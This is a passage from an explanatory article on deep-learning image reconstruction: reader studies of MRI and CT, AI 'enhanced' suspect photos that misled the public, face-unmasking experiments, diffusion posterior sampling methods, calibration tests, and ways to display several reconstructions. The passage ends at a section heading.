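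There is good evidence that readers like the results. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients without knowing which of each pair came from the faster scan. Their ratings showed that the faster scans preserved image quality in half the time. But higher perceived quality does not necessarily mean more information. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* applied conventional and deep-learning reconstruction to identical raw data from breast scans. With deep learning, readers perceived substantially better contrast, although the measured contrast hardly changed.

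### Finding microbleeds and metastases

A better test is whether readers find more of what is really there. Two studies from the University of Tokyo tested super-resolution reconstruction this way. The software first removes noise and then enlarges the image, using zeros for the fine patterns the scanner did not measure. A second network removes the ripples these zeros cause around edges.

Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*, looked for microbleeds, tiny traces of bleeding in the brain, in 69 patients. The patients had 46 microbleeds, 30 of them smaller than 2.5 millimetres. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, studied 47 patients with 117 tumours that had spread to the brain. Both studies compared super-resolution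 deep-learning reconstruction with ordinary deep-learning reconstruction, which removes noise without the super-resolution step. Three readers examined the two versions of each scan in separate sessions, without knowing which software had produced them.

Readers marked each suspected lesion and rated their confidence in each mark. The main result was a figure of merit, roughly the chance that a reader rates a real lesion higher than the most suspicious false mark on a scan without lesions.

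| | Microbleeds, ordinary | Microbleeds, super-resolution | Metastases, ordinary | Metastases, super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of merit | 0.645 | 0.690 | 0.797 | 0.842 |
| Lesions found, by reader | 48%, 41%, 41% | 52%, 46%, 43% | 81%, 87%, 65% | 79%, 91%, 69% |
| False alarms, by reader | 45, 23, 20 | 39, 18, 9 | 95, 166, 71 | 72, 133, 39 |

The figure of merit rose by 0.045 in both studies. Both increases were statistically significant, though the increase for metastases was barely so. No reader found significantly more lesions. With super-resolution, each reader found one or two more of the 46 microbleeds, and one reader found three fewer metastases.

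The total number of false alarms fell by about a quarter in both studies. It would probably have risen if the super-resolution step had often invented spots that looked like lesions. The studies are therefore evidence that a sharper reconstruction can help readers without misleading them more often, but they are limited to one manufacturer's software and three readers each. Both versions also came from deep learning, so comparing them cannot reveal false structures that appear in both.

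Even with the better images, readers missed about half of the microbleeds. Asari and colleagues counted a microbleed as real if it appeared on another type of MRI scan, which was more sensitive to traces of blood and took 194 seconds instead of 124. The improvement from new software was small compared with what the extra measurement revealed.

### More suspicion, with and without a stroke

Sharper images can also make the doctors who read them more suspicious in general. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, studied X-ray (CT) scans of 100 people who came to an emergency department with a suspected stroke. An MRI scan within a day confirmed a fresh stroke in 50 and found none in the other 50. Two trainee radiologists and two neuroradiologists scored a conventional and a deep-learning version of each CT scan from 1 (no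 stroke visible) to 5 (definite stroke).

All four readers gave the deep-learning version higher average scores, both for people with a stroke and for people without one. Accuracy depended on which group's scores rose more.

| Reader | Average rise, stroke | Average rise, no stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee 1 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Trainee 2 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Neuroradiologist 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Neuroradiologist 2 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

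The new images helped the trainees tell the groups apart, because their scores rose more for people with a stroke than for people without one. The neuroradiologists' scores rose more for people without a stroke. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen stroke patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without a stroke, with ties counted as half. The area rose from 0.844 to 0.888 for the trainees and fell from 0.911 to 0.857 for the neuroradiologists. The study had four readers, so this difference between trainees and neuroradiologists may not hold elsewhere, and no single reader's change was significant.

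The two neuroradiologists together made 100 readings of people without a stroke. They rated a stroke as more than 75% likely in 3 of these readings with the conventional images and in 15 with the deep-learning images. One 79-year-old patient had come in with slurred speech, and none of the four readers saw a stroke on the conventional image. On the deep-learning image, one reader thought a stroke highly probable and the other three gave it an intermediate probability. MRI scans within 30 minutes and four days later showed no fresh stroke.

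Kim and colleagues suspect that these errors arose because the software made old damage more visible and the readers took it for new damage. If so, the readers drew the wrong conclusion from real detail, not invented detail. The researchers advise experienced readers to look at the conventional image as well. This advice is sensible but untested, because the readers scored the two versions separately and no group used them together.

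### Enhanced photographs of suspects

Many people first saw this problem in a picture of Barack Obama. In June 2020, soon after the release of PULSE, the face-sharpening method described earlier, a user gave it a pixelated photograph of Obama and posted the result, a white man's face. Pictures of many different faces look the same when reduced to a few pixels, and the one PULSE returns depends on its search and on the faces its image generator learned to produce. The example became a standard illustration of bias in image software.

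People who knew Obama's face could see the mistake immediately, but such mistakes are much harder to notice when the person is unknown, as in a police appeal. On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The next day, the FBI published stairwell camera images of a person of interest. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance the images, and it produced a different face. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared one of these pictures, describing it as much clearer than the others in the media. It later edited the post to say that the image appeared to be AI-enhanced.

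When the authorities released a photograph of the arrested suspect, some people compared it with the altered image and concluded from differences in the nose, mouth and chin that the police had the wrong man. In this case, the invented detail led people to doubt a genuine photograph rather than to accuse an innocent person.

The altered picture also failed a test that PULSE builds into its search, because it did not match even the visible parts of the original photograph. The man's shirt had a design with an American flag and what looked like an eagle, and Grok replaced it with a white patch of random shapes. It also changed the outline of his sunglasses. Anyone with the original could check these details. The altered picture carried a Grok watermark, but this label alone did not stop the sheriff's office from sharing it.

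In January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users on X asked Grok to remove the mask from a frame of an eyewitness video, and a realistic face began to circulate with the name Steve Grove. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), at least two men of that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, became targets of public anger. Neither was involved in the shooting, and journalists later identified the agent as someone else.

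NPR reported at the time that it was unclear where the name came from. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*, write that someone ran a reverse image search on the unmasked picture, which led to the publisher. If they are right, the invented face produced the accusation. If the name came from elsewhere, the face may only have made an existing rumour more convincing.

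AI enhancement can invent details of objects as well as faces. After a second fatal shooting in Minneapolis, of Alex Pretti, the government released a photograph of a confiscated gun. CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) reports that people used AI tools to sharpen blurry video and look for the same gun. The tools produced a detailed image of a gun that did not match the one in the photograph.

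News reports cover the enhanced images that caused trouble, but not how many others people ignored or recognised as guesses. From these cases alone, one cannot estimate how often viewers are misled.

### How close an unmasked face comes

Cooper and Farid measured how well such faces match the real person. They used ArcFace, a face recognition system that turns each face into a list of 512 numbers and compares two lists on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Four collections of photographs served as material:

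- 400 people, half of them women, in equal numbers of Black, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian faces, with one photograph each
- 100 people with two photographs each, taken in different settings
- 91 US senators, each with an official portrait and a picture in a COVID mask
- 63 pairs of celebrities who look alike

The second collection shows what a true match looks like, and pairs of strangers of the same gender and race from the first collection show what a mismatch looks like. For the main test, Cooper and Farid removed the lower half of each of the 400 faces and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to return the full face. They tested Grok on only 80 of them because they had to use its website by hand.

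| Pair of faces | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same person, two photographs | 0.71 |
| Original and Gemini's version | 0.52 |
| Original and Grok's version | 0.51 |
| Original and ChatGPT's version | 0.34 |
| Celebrity lookalikes | 0.15 |
| Strangers of the same gender and race | 0.04 |

The generated faces resemble the originals much more than a lookalike does, but clearly less than a second photograph of the same person does. Even this resemblance may overstate how well the software guesses, because the input included the upper half of each face, with the same lighting and pose as in the original. Part of the similarity therefore comes from eyes and a forehead that the software did not have to guess. Cooper and Farid do not report how high the visible half would score alone, so it is hard to tell how much the invented half contributes.

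The test on senators is closer to real use, because the masked picture and the portrait come from different occasions. Gemini's average fell to 0.38, while ChatGPT's rose somewhat from the first test, to 0.41. A close-fitting mask shows something of the jaw beneath it, which may have helped ChatGPT. In the main test, both systems scored slightly lower on women's faces. Scores there also varied by race, with ChatGPT doing better on South Asian faces than on the others and Gemini doing worse on East Asian faces.

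In the most telling test, ChatGPT generated 100 faces from one photograph of a masked senator. Their similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42, while Gemini's ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. Each score compares a generated face with the real one, so two faces with the same score may still look different from each other. The two systems also differed in which senators they reconstructed most accurately, since one system's scores explained only 18% of the variation in the other's.

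Whether a reverse image search puts the right person first could depend on which of the hundred generated faces the user happened to get. This rough estimate assumes that strangers' scores follow a bell curve with the average of 0.04 and standard deviation of 0.08 that Cooper and Farid measured, and that a generated face scores against strangers as a real face does. In a search through a million strangers, about 900 would match the generated face better than the real person does if that person's score is 0.29. At 0.42 there would be about one, and at 0.54 almost certainly none. If the right person is not in the collection, as may be true of an agent whose face is not online, every match is wrong.

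Cooper and Farid conclude that these tools are unsuitable for identifying people. They say that better models may produce more accurate faces, but that an unmasked image is at best a good guess. Better models can improve the guess by learning how the upper and lower halves of faces go together, but they cannot recover a scar or a beard that the mask covers completely and that nothing else in the picture reveals.

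The face that spread after the Minneapolis shooting was one such guess. A user who had seen ten versions, each with a different jaw, might have realised that the software could not determine what the agent looked like. They might also have picked the version that best resembled somebody they already suspected. We can't tell from the news cases or the experiment which is more likely, because Cooper and Farid tested software rather than viewers, and no comparison group in Minneapolis or Utah saw several faces.

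## How posterior sampling draws many reconstructions

To show several possible versions of a scan or a face, software has to draw repeatedly from the posterior distribution. Many current methods use a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. On its own, a diffusion model produces images like those it learned from, so it can serve as the prior. The hard part is steering it towards images that fit a particular measurement without distorting how often each possibility appears.

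### From noise to an image

Training starts with clean images that the software deliberately ruins. At noise level t, it shrinks a clean image x₀ and adds random noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 (a clean image) to almost 0 (pure noise), often in a thousand small steps. A network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy image x_t. This question is underdetermined because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. Training penalises squared error, so the best possible network returns the average of those clean images, m(x_t).

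From this average one can calculate the score, the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its probability fastest. Formally, it is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability:

score = ∇ log p(x_t) = (√ᾱ_t · m(x_t) − x_t) / (1 − ᾱ_t)

The score points from the noisy image towards a shrunken copy of its estimated clean version. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise, then repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds a little fresh noise. The steps remove more noise than the software adds, so a sharp image emerges. With an exact score and very fine steps, each kind of image would appear as often as it does in the prior.

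### Adding the measurement

Drawing from the posterior works the same way, but with the score of the posterior distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' formula into a sum, so for a measurement y

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The posterior score is the prior score plus a likelihood score. The denominator in Bayes' formula drops out because it does not depend on the image. The trained network supplies the prior score, so only the likelihood score is missing.

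This split lets one network handle many tasks. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) point out in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* that filling a different hole in a photograph changes the likelihood but needs no new training. The alternative is to train a network that takes the measurement as an input. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) report in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* that such networks typically do worse when measurement conditions change.

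For a clean image, the likelihood is easy to calculate with the forward model. For a half-noisy image it is not, because the measurement came from the unknown clean image underneath. The likelihood is therefore an average over every clean image that could be there:

p(y | x_t) = ∫ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | x_t) dx₀

The forward model gives the first factor, p(y | x₀). The second is a distribution of clean images, and the network gives only its average. One could draw clean images from that distribution, but each draw requires running the rest of the denoising process. With 1,000 steps, 100 draws per step and an average of 500 steps still to run, a single reconstruction would take about 50 million network evaluations instead of 1,000.

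### The DPS shortcut

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, avoid this calculation by putting the average in place of the whole distribution. Their method, DPS, treats m(x_t) as if it were the true clean image and checks it against the measurement. One sample takes these steps:

1. Start with an image x_T of pure random noise.
2. For t = T, T − 1, …, 1:
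   - Use the network to estimate the clean image m(x_t) and the score.
   - Take an ordinary denoising step, x′ = (x_t + β_t · score) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · fresh noise, where β_t sets the size of the step.
   - Apply the forward model A to the estimate and compute the mismatch ‖y − A(m(x_t))‖².
   - Correct the image by moving against the gradient of the mismatch with respect to x_t: x_{t−1} = x′ − ρ · ∇‖y − A(m(x_t))‖².
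3. Return x₀. For another sample, start again with new random numbers.

In theory, the measurement noise determines the step size ρ. In practice, Chung and colleagues set ρ to an adjustable constant, ζ, divided by the size of the mismatch, and the user has to tune ζ for each kind of problem. A larger ζ gives the measurement more weight relative to the prior. Tuning ζ for the best-looking images therefore also changes how often each possible reconstruction appears.

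### Why the average misleads

A variant of the coarse pixel shows what goes wrong. Suppose the two fine values are either (2,2) or (8,8), with equal probability. The camera reads 6, and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The bright pair is 2 units from the reading and the dark pair is 4 units away, so by Bayes' formula the bright pair is almost certain, and only about one posterior sample in 400 should be dark.

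Partway through the denoising, the noisy image still leaves both pairs possible. The table gives the strength of the push towards the bright pair at three such moments. A negative number is a push towards the dark pair. (The push is the rate at which the log-likelihood rises with the chance of the bright pair, and the DPS column uses the theoretical step size.)

| Chance that the bright pair lies beneath the noise | Estimated average | Exact push | DPS | Gaussian approximation |
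|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 67% | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 1.1 | −8.4 | −2.0 |

At first, DPS pushes three times as hard as it should. It stops pushing when the estimated average reaches 6, although no real pair has that brightness. When the image is already 90% likely to be bright, DPS pushes it back towards the dark pair, because the estimated average is then 7.4, which is further from the reading than 6 is.

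In the last column, a bell curve, which has a spread as well as an average, replaces the distribution of clean images. *Pseudoinverse-Guided Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (Song et al., 2023) sets this spread in advance, while a later method, TMPD, calculates it from the network. Both methods add the uncertainty about the clean image to the measurement error, which makes the push weaker. In the first row, the average brightness has a variance of 9 and the measurement error a variance of 1, so the push is a tenth as strong as in DPS. But a bell curve has only one peak, so this method also treats 6 as the ideal brightness.

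Gaussian approximations also apply to fewer problems. With noisy measurements, their formulas require a linear forward model and bell-curve noise, whereas DPS can handle nonlinear models and other kinds of noise. Calculating the full spread for a large image also takes a lot of computation, so practical versions simplify it further.

### Wrong shares and invented modes

Burns and Fridovich-Keil traced how such errors affect the finished samples. They replaced the prior with a finite list of known examples, typically a few thousand. This turns the troublesome average over clean images into a weighted sum that a computer can calculate at every noise level. They could then compare each method with a nearly correct posterior partway through the process. Their test problems were small, and they used the exact prior score, so the errors could not have come from a poorly trained network.

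In three of these problems, the prior had several modes but a precise, linear measurement left only one. Both Gaussian approximations still produced some samples from the other modes, which fitted the prior but contradicted the measurement. Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute this to an overestimated spread. Some samples strayed so far from the images that fit the measurement that the process continued almost as if it were using the prior alone. They warn that in MRI such an error could turn data from a patient with a tumour into a tumour-free image.

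On the same problems, DPS ended with roughly the right average but had the wrong spread throughout. With nonlinear forward models, it missed some modes, gave others the wrong share of samples and added modes that were not in the posterior. Tuning ζ reduced some of these errors, but setting it too high could make all the samples collapse into a single mode, sometimes one that was not in the posterior.

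Researchers had mainly expected trouble when measurements were nonlinear or the posterior had several modes. These results show that a prior with several modes is enough to cause errors, and priors for natural or medical images almost always have many modes. The results do not show how often such errors occur on real scans, where nobody can calculate the correct posterior.

### How to test calibration

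Testing a sampler requires cases in which the truth is known. One method is to draw nine samples for each case and sort their values for a single pixel, say, together with the true value. If the sampler is correct, the true value is like a tenth draw, so over many cases it should fall in each of the ten positions about 10% of the time.

*Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026) explains how to read the resulting histogram. If the truth lands too often at either end, the samples are too similar. If it lands too often in the middle, they are too varied, and if it lands too often on one side, they are biased. A related test, the coverage test, checks whether a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time actually does.

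If the true images come from the same prior that the sampler uses, a failed test must be the sampler's fault. With real images, the failure could also come from the prior or the forward model, because the test checks all three together. *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) notes that its own calibration check has this limitation. The check therefore cannot show which of the three caused an error.

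A sampler can also pass a coverage test without being useful. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) notes that even the prior passes if the test averages over all measurements. For example, if 30% of patients have a bright spot, software that ignores the scan and draws a spot 30% of the time has the right overall frequency. Averaging can also hide errors when samples are too varied for some measurements and too similar for others. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) recommends testing groups of cases separately, which catches such errors if they differ between the chosen groups.

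### The samplers against exact references

Zach and colleagues built a benchmark in which the correct posterior is available. They used rows of 64 numbers instead of images, with the jumps between neighbouring numbers following a known distribution. They degraded the rows by adding noise, blurring them, deleting about 60% of the values or keeping only some of the frequencies, as a faster MRI scan does. For these rows, Gibbs sampling, a slower method, can draw reference samples from the posterior with essentially no approximation.

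They compared three samplers: DPS, DiffPIR and DPnP. DiffPIR compromises between the estimated clean image and the measurement, then adds noise again. DPnP alternates between drawing a clean signal that could underlie the noisy one and drawing a signal that fits the measurement. Each sampler produced 50 samples for each of 1,000 test signals.

To measure coverage, Zach and colleagues ranked the 50 samples by their exact posterior probability. A true signal counted as covered if it was at least as probable as the 45th sample, which should happen about 90% of the time. These are the results for blurred signals:

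| Jumps between neighbouring values | Reference | DPS | DiffPIR | DPnP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 89% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Laplace distribution (more large jumps) | 90% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Sometimes exactly zero | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Occasionally enormous | 91% | 100% | 97% | 50% |

Coverage near 0% means that the samples cluster too tightly around the most probable signal. Coverage of 100% is also bad, because it can result from samples that are all very improbable. Signals with some jumps of exactly zero have flat stretches, and tiny ripples in the samples there may have made every sample far less probable than the true signal. Zach and colleagues conclude that none of the three samplers is calibrated.

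The test is strict because it applies to all 64 values at once. If the posterior were a bell curve, samples with a standard deviation 20% too small would cover only about 11% of true signals, even though the 90% range for any single value would still contain the truth 81% of the time. Zero coverage is therefore clear evidence of miscalibration, but it doesn't show that all the samples were nearly identical.

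A sampler can fail this test even when the average of its samples is very accurate. On blurred signals with bell-curve or Laplace jumps, the average of DiffPIR's samples had an error only 0.07 decibels above the minimum, yet its coverage was zero. Zach and colleagues had tuned the samplers for accurate averages, so other settings might give better coverage.

They also replaced the trained network with a nearly exact denoiser. Most of the low coverage figures hardly changed, so those were mainly caused by how the samplers used the measurement. The network mattered more for signals with some jumps of exactly zero, where replacing it lowered DPnP's coverage from 100% to between 31% and 41%.

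Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) compared samplers that fill in missing energy readings from a particle detector. DDRM was overconfident. DDNM had the best balance of accuracy and calibration, and RePaint performed comparably. So calibration has to be checked for each sampler and task.

### Ten samples that agree

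Suppose a patient's scan implies a 30% probability of a lesion. Ten correct posterior samples would all be free of lesions only about 3% of the time, so ten clean images would be good evidence against a probability that high. But if a narrow sampler draws the lesion only 4% of the time, ten clean images appear in about two cases out of three. A doctor looking at them can't tell whether the scan makes a lesion unlikely or the sampler draws lesions too rarely. Drawing a thousand samples would estimate the sampler's 4% more precisely but wouldn't reveal that the correct probability is 30%.

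*The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026) found a similar error in a sampler that reconstructs spotted discs from astronomical data. The samples were about right for features strong enough to detect, but they left out fainter features too often.

A wrong prior can have the same effect even if the sampler is perfect. If lesions are only a tenth as common in the training images as among the patients, the odds of a lesion in this example fall from 3:7 to 3:70, again a probability of about 4%. A calibration test with true images drawn from the learned prior would not reveal the problem, because the sampler represents that prior correctly. The test needs images from patients like those the software will serve.

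Ten samples are also too few to rule out rare possibilities. A lesion with a 5% probability is missing from ten correct samples about 60% of the time, so a useful display may need deliberately chosen samples rather than the first ten.

### What the newest guarantees cover

Probably no sampler can be both fast and accurate on every problem. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) cites proofs that posterior sampling can be intractable even if the forward model is linear and the prior is easy to sample. These proofs rest on standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

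An example from cryptography shows that posterior sampling can be hard even when generating images is easy. Suppose that each image consists of a secret and a scrambled version of it. To generate such an image, one just picks a secret and scrambles it. But if the measurement shows only the scrambled half, drawing a posterior sample means recovering the secret, which amounts to breaking the code. Guarantees for posterior sampling must therefore restrict the kind of problem or allow a very long running time.

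Posterior-DDIM, the method in *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), is limited to linear forward models with bell-curve noise. It treats each measured combination of pixels separately. For the coarse pixel, it first sets the sum of the two fine values from the reading, with a suitable amount of noise. Once the partly denoised image is more precise than the reading, it uses the prior to refine the sum. The difference between the two values comes from the prior throughout. Jiao and colleagues prove that the samples converge to the posterior as the steps become finer, provided that the learned prior is exact.

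The method also needs only 100 network evaluations per sample, against 1,000 for DPS in the same comparison, and image quality hardly improves beyond 80 evaluations. But the best images came from a version that adds no fresh noise to the measured combinations after the prior takes over. The proof requires fresh noise there, so it doesn't cover the version that produced the reported results.

Jiao and colleagues tested image quality rather than calibration, but their figures allow a rough check. A single posterior sample has twice the minimum squared error, and the average of four has 1.25 times the minimum, so averaging four correct samples should improve accuracy by about 2 decibels. When they enlarged photographs and filled in missing pixels, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.0 decibels. The samples were probably too similar, although a biased average could also explain the small gain.

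Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion*, do the computationally demanding calculation that DPS avoids. At every step, their method runs a set of inner simulations to find clean images that fit both the current noisy image and the measurement. It then averages these images to estimate the posterior score. The method also works for nonlinear forward models, but each step of the main process requires many inner steps.

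Chang and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error that can hold even for posteriors with several modes. The limit weakens when the prior and the measurement conflict. The researchers measure this conflict by dividing the best possible fit to the measurement by the average fit over the prior. For the noiseless coarse pixel, 5% of all pairs had a reading of 5, so the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. The ratio would be 10,000 for a reading that only one pair in 10,000 would produce.

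The proof also limits how far apart the modes can be. A simple example is a prior made of two equal bell curves, with a measurement that gives no information about which one is right. The condition that makes all parts of the method converge holds only if the centres are less than about 2.24 standard deviations apart, and below 2 the two peaks merge into one. In this example, the guarantee covers two distinct peaks only when they are barely separate.

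*Kinetic Langevin Meets Split Gibbs* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) offers a faster sampler with a stronger restriction. On one blurred photograph, the sampler reached a set accuracy in 31.5 seconds, while two related samplers took 46.6 and 52.2 seconds. But the proof requires a prior with a single peak that falls away steadily on all sides. In the coarse pixel example, if the edges (2,8) and (8,2) are equally common, such a prior must make the flat pair (5,5) at least as probable as either edge. That excludes printed text, where each edge is twice as common as the flat pair.

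Another option is to correct the samples afterwards. Scope Crafts, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *A Stabilized Path-Space Approach to Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, train an additional steering term and then weight each sample. If a sampler draws a lesion 10% of the time when the right share is 30%, each image with a lesion gets a weight of 3 and each image without one gets a weight of 7/9. Weighted averages then approach the correct values as the number of samples grows. However, the method requires new training for each measurement, and weighting cannot restore a mode that never appears among the samples.

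Developers can also train a sampler for calibration directly. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* adds a penalty during training whenever coverage is too high or too low. Of the penalties compared, only this one brought the samples into the range expected of a calibrated posterior on all three imaging problems. The accuracy of single estimates hardly changed. The penalty still averages coverage over measurements, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

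## Showing a range of reconstructions to a person

Even with a perfectly calibrated sampler, a few random samples often miss rare possibilities. A feature with a probability of 2% is absent from five samples about 90% of the time, and a user who wants a 95% chance of seeing it has to look through 149 samples. Few doctors have time for that, so researchers have looked for ways to condense many samples into a few images, a map or a single measurement.

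### Five images out of a hundred

In *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration* (2023), Cohen, Bahat and colleagues covered the eyes or mouth in photographs of faces and used a diffusion sampler to fill the gap. For one face, none of 10 samples had glasses, but 2 out of 100 did. They attribute this to heavy-tailed posterior distributions, in which most samples are nearly alike and a few are very different.

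Kurtosis, a standard measure of heavy tails, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that appears in 2% of samples has a kurtosis of about 48, and one that appears in half of them has a kurtosis of 1. Cohen and colleagues measured kurtosis along the direction in which each face's samples varied most. It was above 5 for about 12% of the faces, compared with about 0.12% for bell curves of the same dimension. Random samples work well when the tails are light. For example, if two possibilities are equally likely, five samples include both 94% of the time.

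Cohen and colleagues compared three ways to choose five images from a hundred samples. All three use a measure of distance between images that reflects visible differences. For faces, this measure came from a network that recognises attributes such as smiles and glasses.

- **Clustering** divides the samples into five groups and shows the image nearest the centre of each. Several groups may show the same common possibility.
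- **Evening out the probabilities** draws images at random but favours those with few close neighbours. This can leave out the most common possibility. In an artificial example, 95% of the points belonged to one cluster, and none of the 20 selected points came from it.
- **Picking the most distant images** makes the set as varied as possible.

The last method works as follows:

1. Draw 100 samples and pick one at random as the first image of the set S.
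2. For every other sample x, find the distance to the most similar image already in S, min d(x, s) over all s in S.
3. Add the sample for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S has five images.

The random first pick usually shows a common possibility, and later picks add the rarer ones.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, judged reconstructions from two tasks, filling in a covered region and enlarging a noisy picture sixteenfold, with 50 faces for each. In the diversity test, the workers saw five random samples and five selected images and chose the more varied set. All three selection methods beat random sampling, and picking the most distant images did best.

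For the coverage test, the researchers drew one more sample from the same model and asked whether any of the five images looked very similar to it. At least one did about 60% of the time for every method, including random sampling, except that evening out the probabilities did worse on covered regions. Since the extra sample was usually a common one, this mainly shows that a varied set can still include the likely possibilities. Neither test measured whether people got a better idea of the real face or of how likely each version was.

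A deliberately varied set no longer shows how likely each image is. Suppose that 90 of 100 samples of a scan show no lesion, 6 show a 3-millimetre lesion, 3 show a 5-millimetre lesion and 1 shows a 12-millimetre lesion. If distance means the difference in lesion size and the first pick has no lesion, the next two picks are the 12-millimetre and 5-millimetre lesions. Two of the three images then show a lesion, although only a tenth of the samples do, and the most common lesion size is missing. Software could restore some of this information by matching each sample to the most similar displayed image and printing each image's share of the samples, which would be 90% for no lesion, 9% for the 5-millimetre lesion and 1% for the 12-millimetre lesion.

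The method also tends to select odd images, because the most distant image in a large pool may be a rare possibility or just look unnatural. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting from a smaller random pool if this happens. An image with a 1% probability appears in a pool of 100 samples about 63% of the time, but in a pool of 20 only about 18% of the time. However, the smaller pool is as likely to leave out a rare lesion as a malformed image.

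Drawing 100 samples to show five is slow, so Cohen and colleagues also tried generating only five, pushing each image away from its nearest neighbour during denoising. Workers found these sets more varied than ordinary samples in 70% of comparisons for enlargement and 60% for covered regions, and preferred their image quality in 63% and 46%, respectively. But the five images are no longer posterior samples, and there is no larger pool from which to count what share of samples each image represents.

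### One pixel at a time

Other displays start from one image, usually the average, and show how it could vary. To see how these displays differ, suppose the coarse pixel's two fine values are either (2,8) or (8,2), with equal probability.

| Display | What the user sees | What the display leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty map | (5,5), with a standard deviation of 3 at each pixel | One pixel is bright exactly when the other is dark |
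| Intervals | 2 to 8 at each pixel | The same link between the pixels |
| Principal component | A slider from (2,8) through (5,5) to (8,2) | (5,5) never occurs |
| Tree | (5,5), splitting into (2,8) and (8,2) at 50% each | Nothing here, but each branch becomes an average if there are more possibilities than branches |

An uncertainty map colours each pixel by its standard deviation across the samples. The map in this example would look the same if the possible pairs were (2,2) and (8,8), which differ in overall brightness and contain no edge. *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components* (Nehme, Yair and Michaeli, 2023) describes the same problem at the edge of an object in an enlarged photograph. The position of the whole edge is uncertain, but the map shows only a band of uncertain pixels.

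Intervals give a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Conformal prediction adds a coverage guarantee. The developer widens the predicted intervals on calibration scans, where the true values are known, until at most a chosen share of those values, such as 10%, falls outside them. The guarantee applies to new scans if they come from the same population as the calibration scans.

For images, such a guarantee typically limits the average share of pixels whose true values fall outside their intervals, as *Posterior-Variance-Based Error Quantification for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2022) notes about an earlier method. Like a high SSIM score, the guarantee can therefore hold even if every pixel of a small lesion falls outside its interval. The lower limits taken together also do not form a possible image, and neither do the upper limits. In the example, the lower limits are (2,2) and the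 upper limits are (8,8), and neither pair averages 5.

### Uncertainty maps for faster MRI scans

In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Giannakopoulos, Gautham Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) added conformal intervals to a standard reconstruction network. They used brain and knee scans from the fastMRI dataset, with accelerations of up to tenfold. A second network predicts a lower and an upper limit for each pixel from the finished reconstruction, and the widths of these intervals form the uncertainty map. Calibration on 689 brain scans widened the intervals by a factor of 1.54 at fourfold acceleration and 1.87 at tenfold, so the uncorrected intervals were much too narrow.

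At fourfold acceleration, the correlation between the slightly blurred map and the similarly blurred true error was 0.91 for brains and 0.80 for knees. A simpler method that predicts only the size of the error reached 0.69 and 0.24. In Giannakopoulos and colleagues' examples, uncertainty rises around lesions at fourfold acceleration and above. They suggest that a tenfold accelerated scan could be a quick check on whether a patient needs a longer one.

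These results show that a map can locate errors without a complete scan for comparison. However, the second network receives only the reconstruction, not the scanner's measurements. If the first network has replaced a lesion with normal-looking tissue, as some networks did in the fastMRI challenge, the second must map the errors from an image in which nothing looks wrong. The high average correlation does not show how accurate the map is in such cases.

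### Separating invented detail from ordinary error

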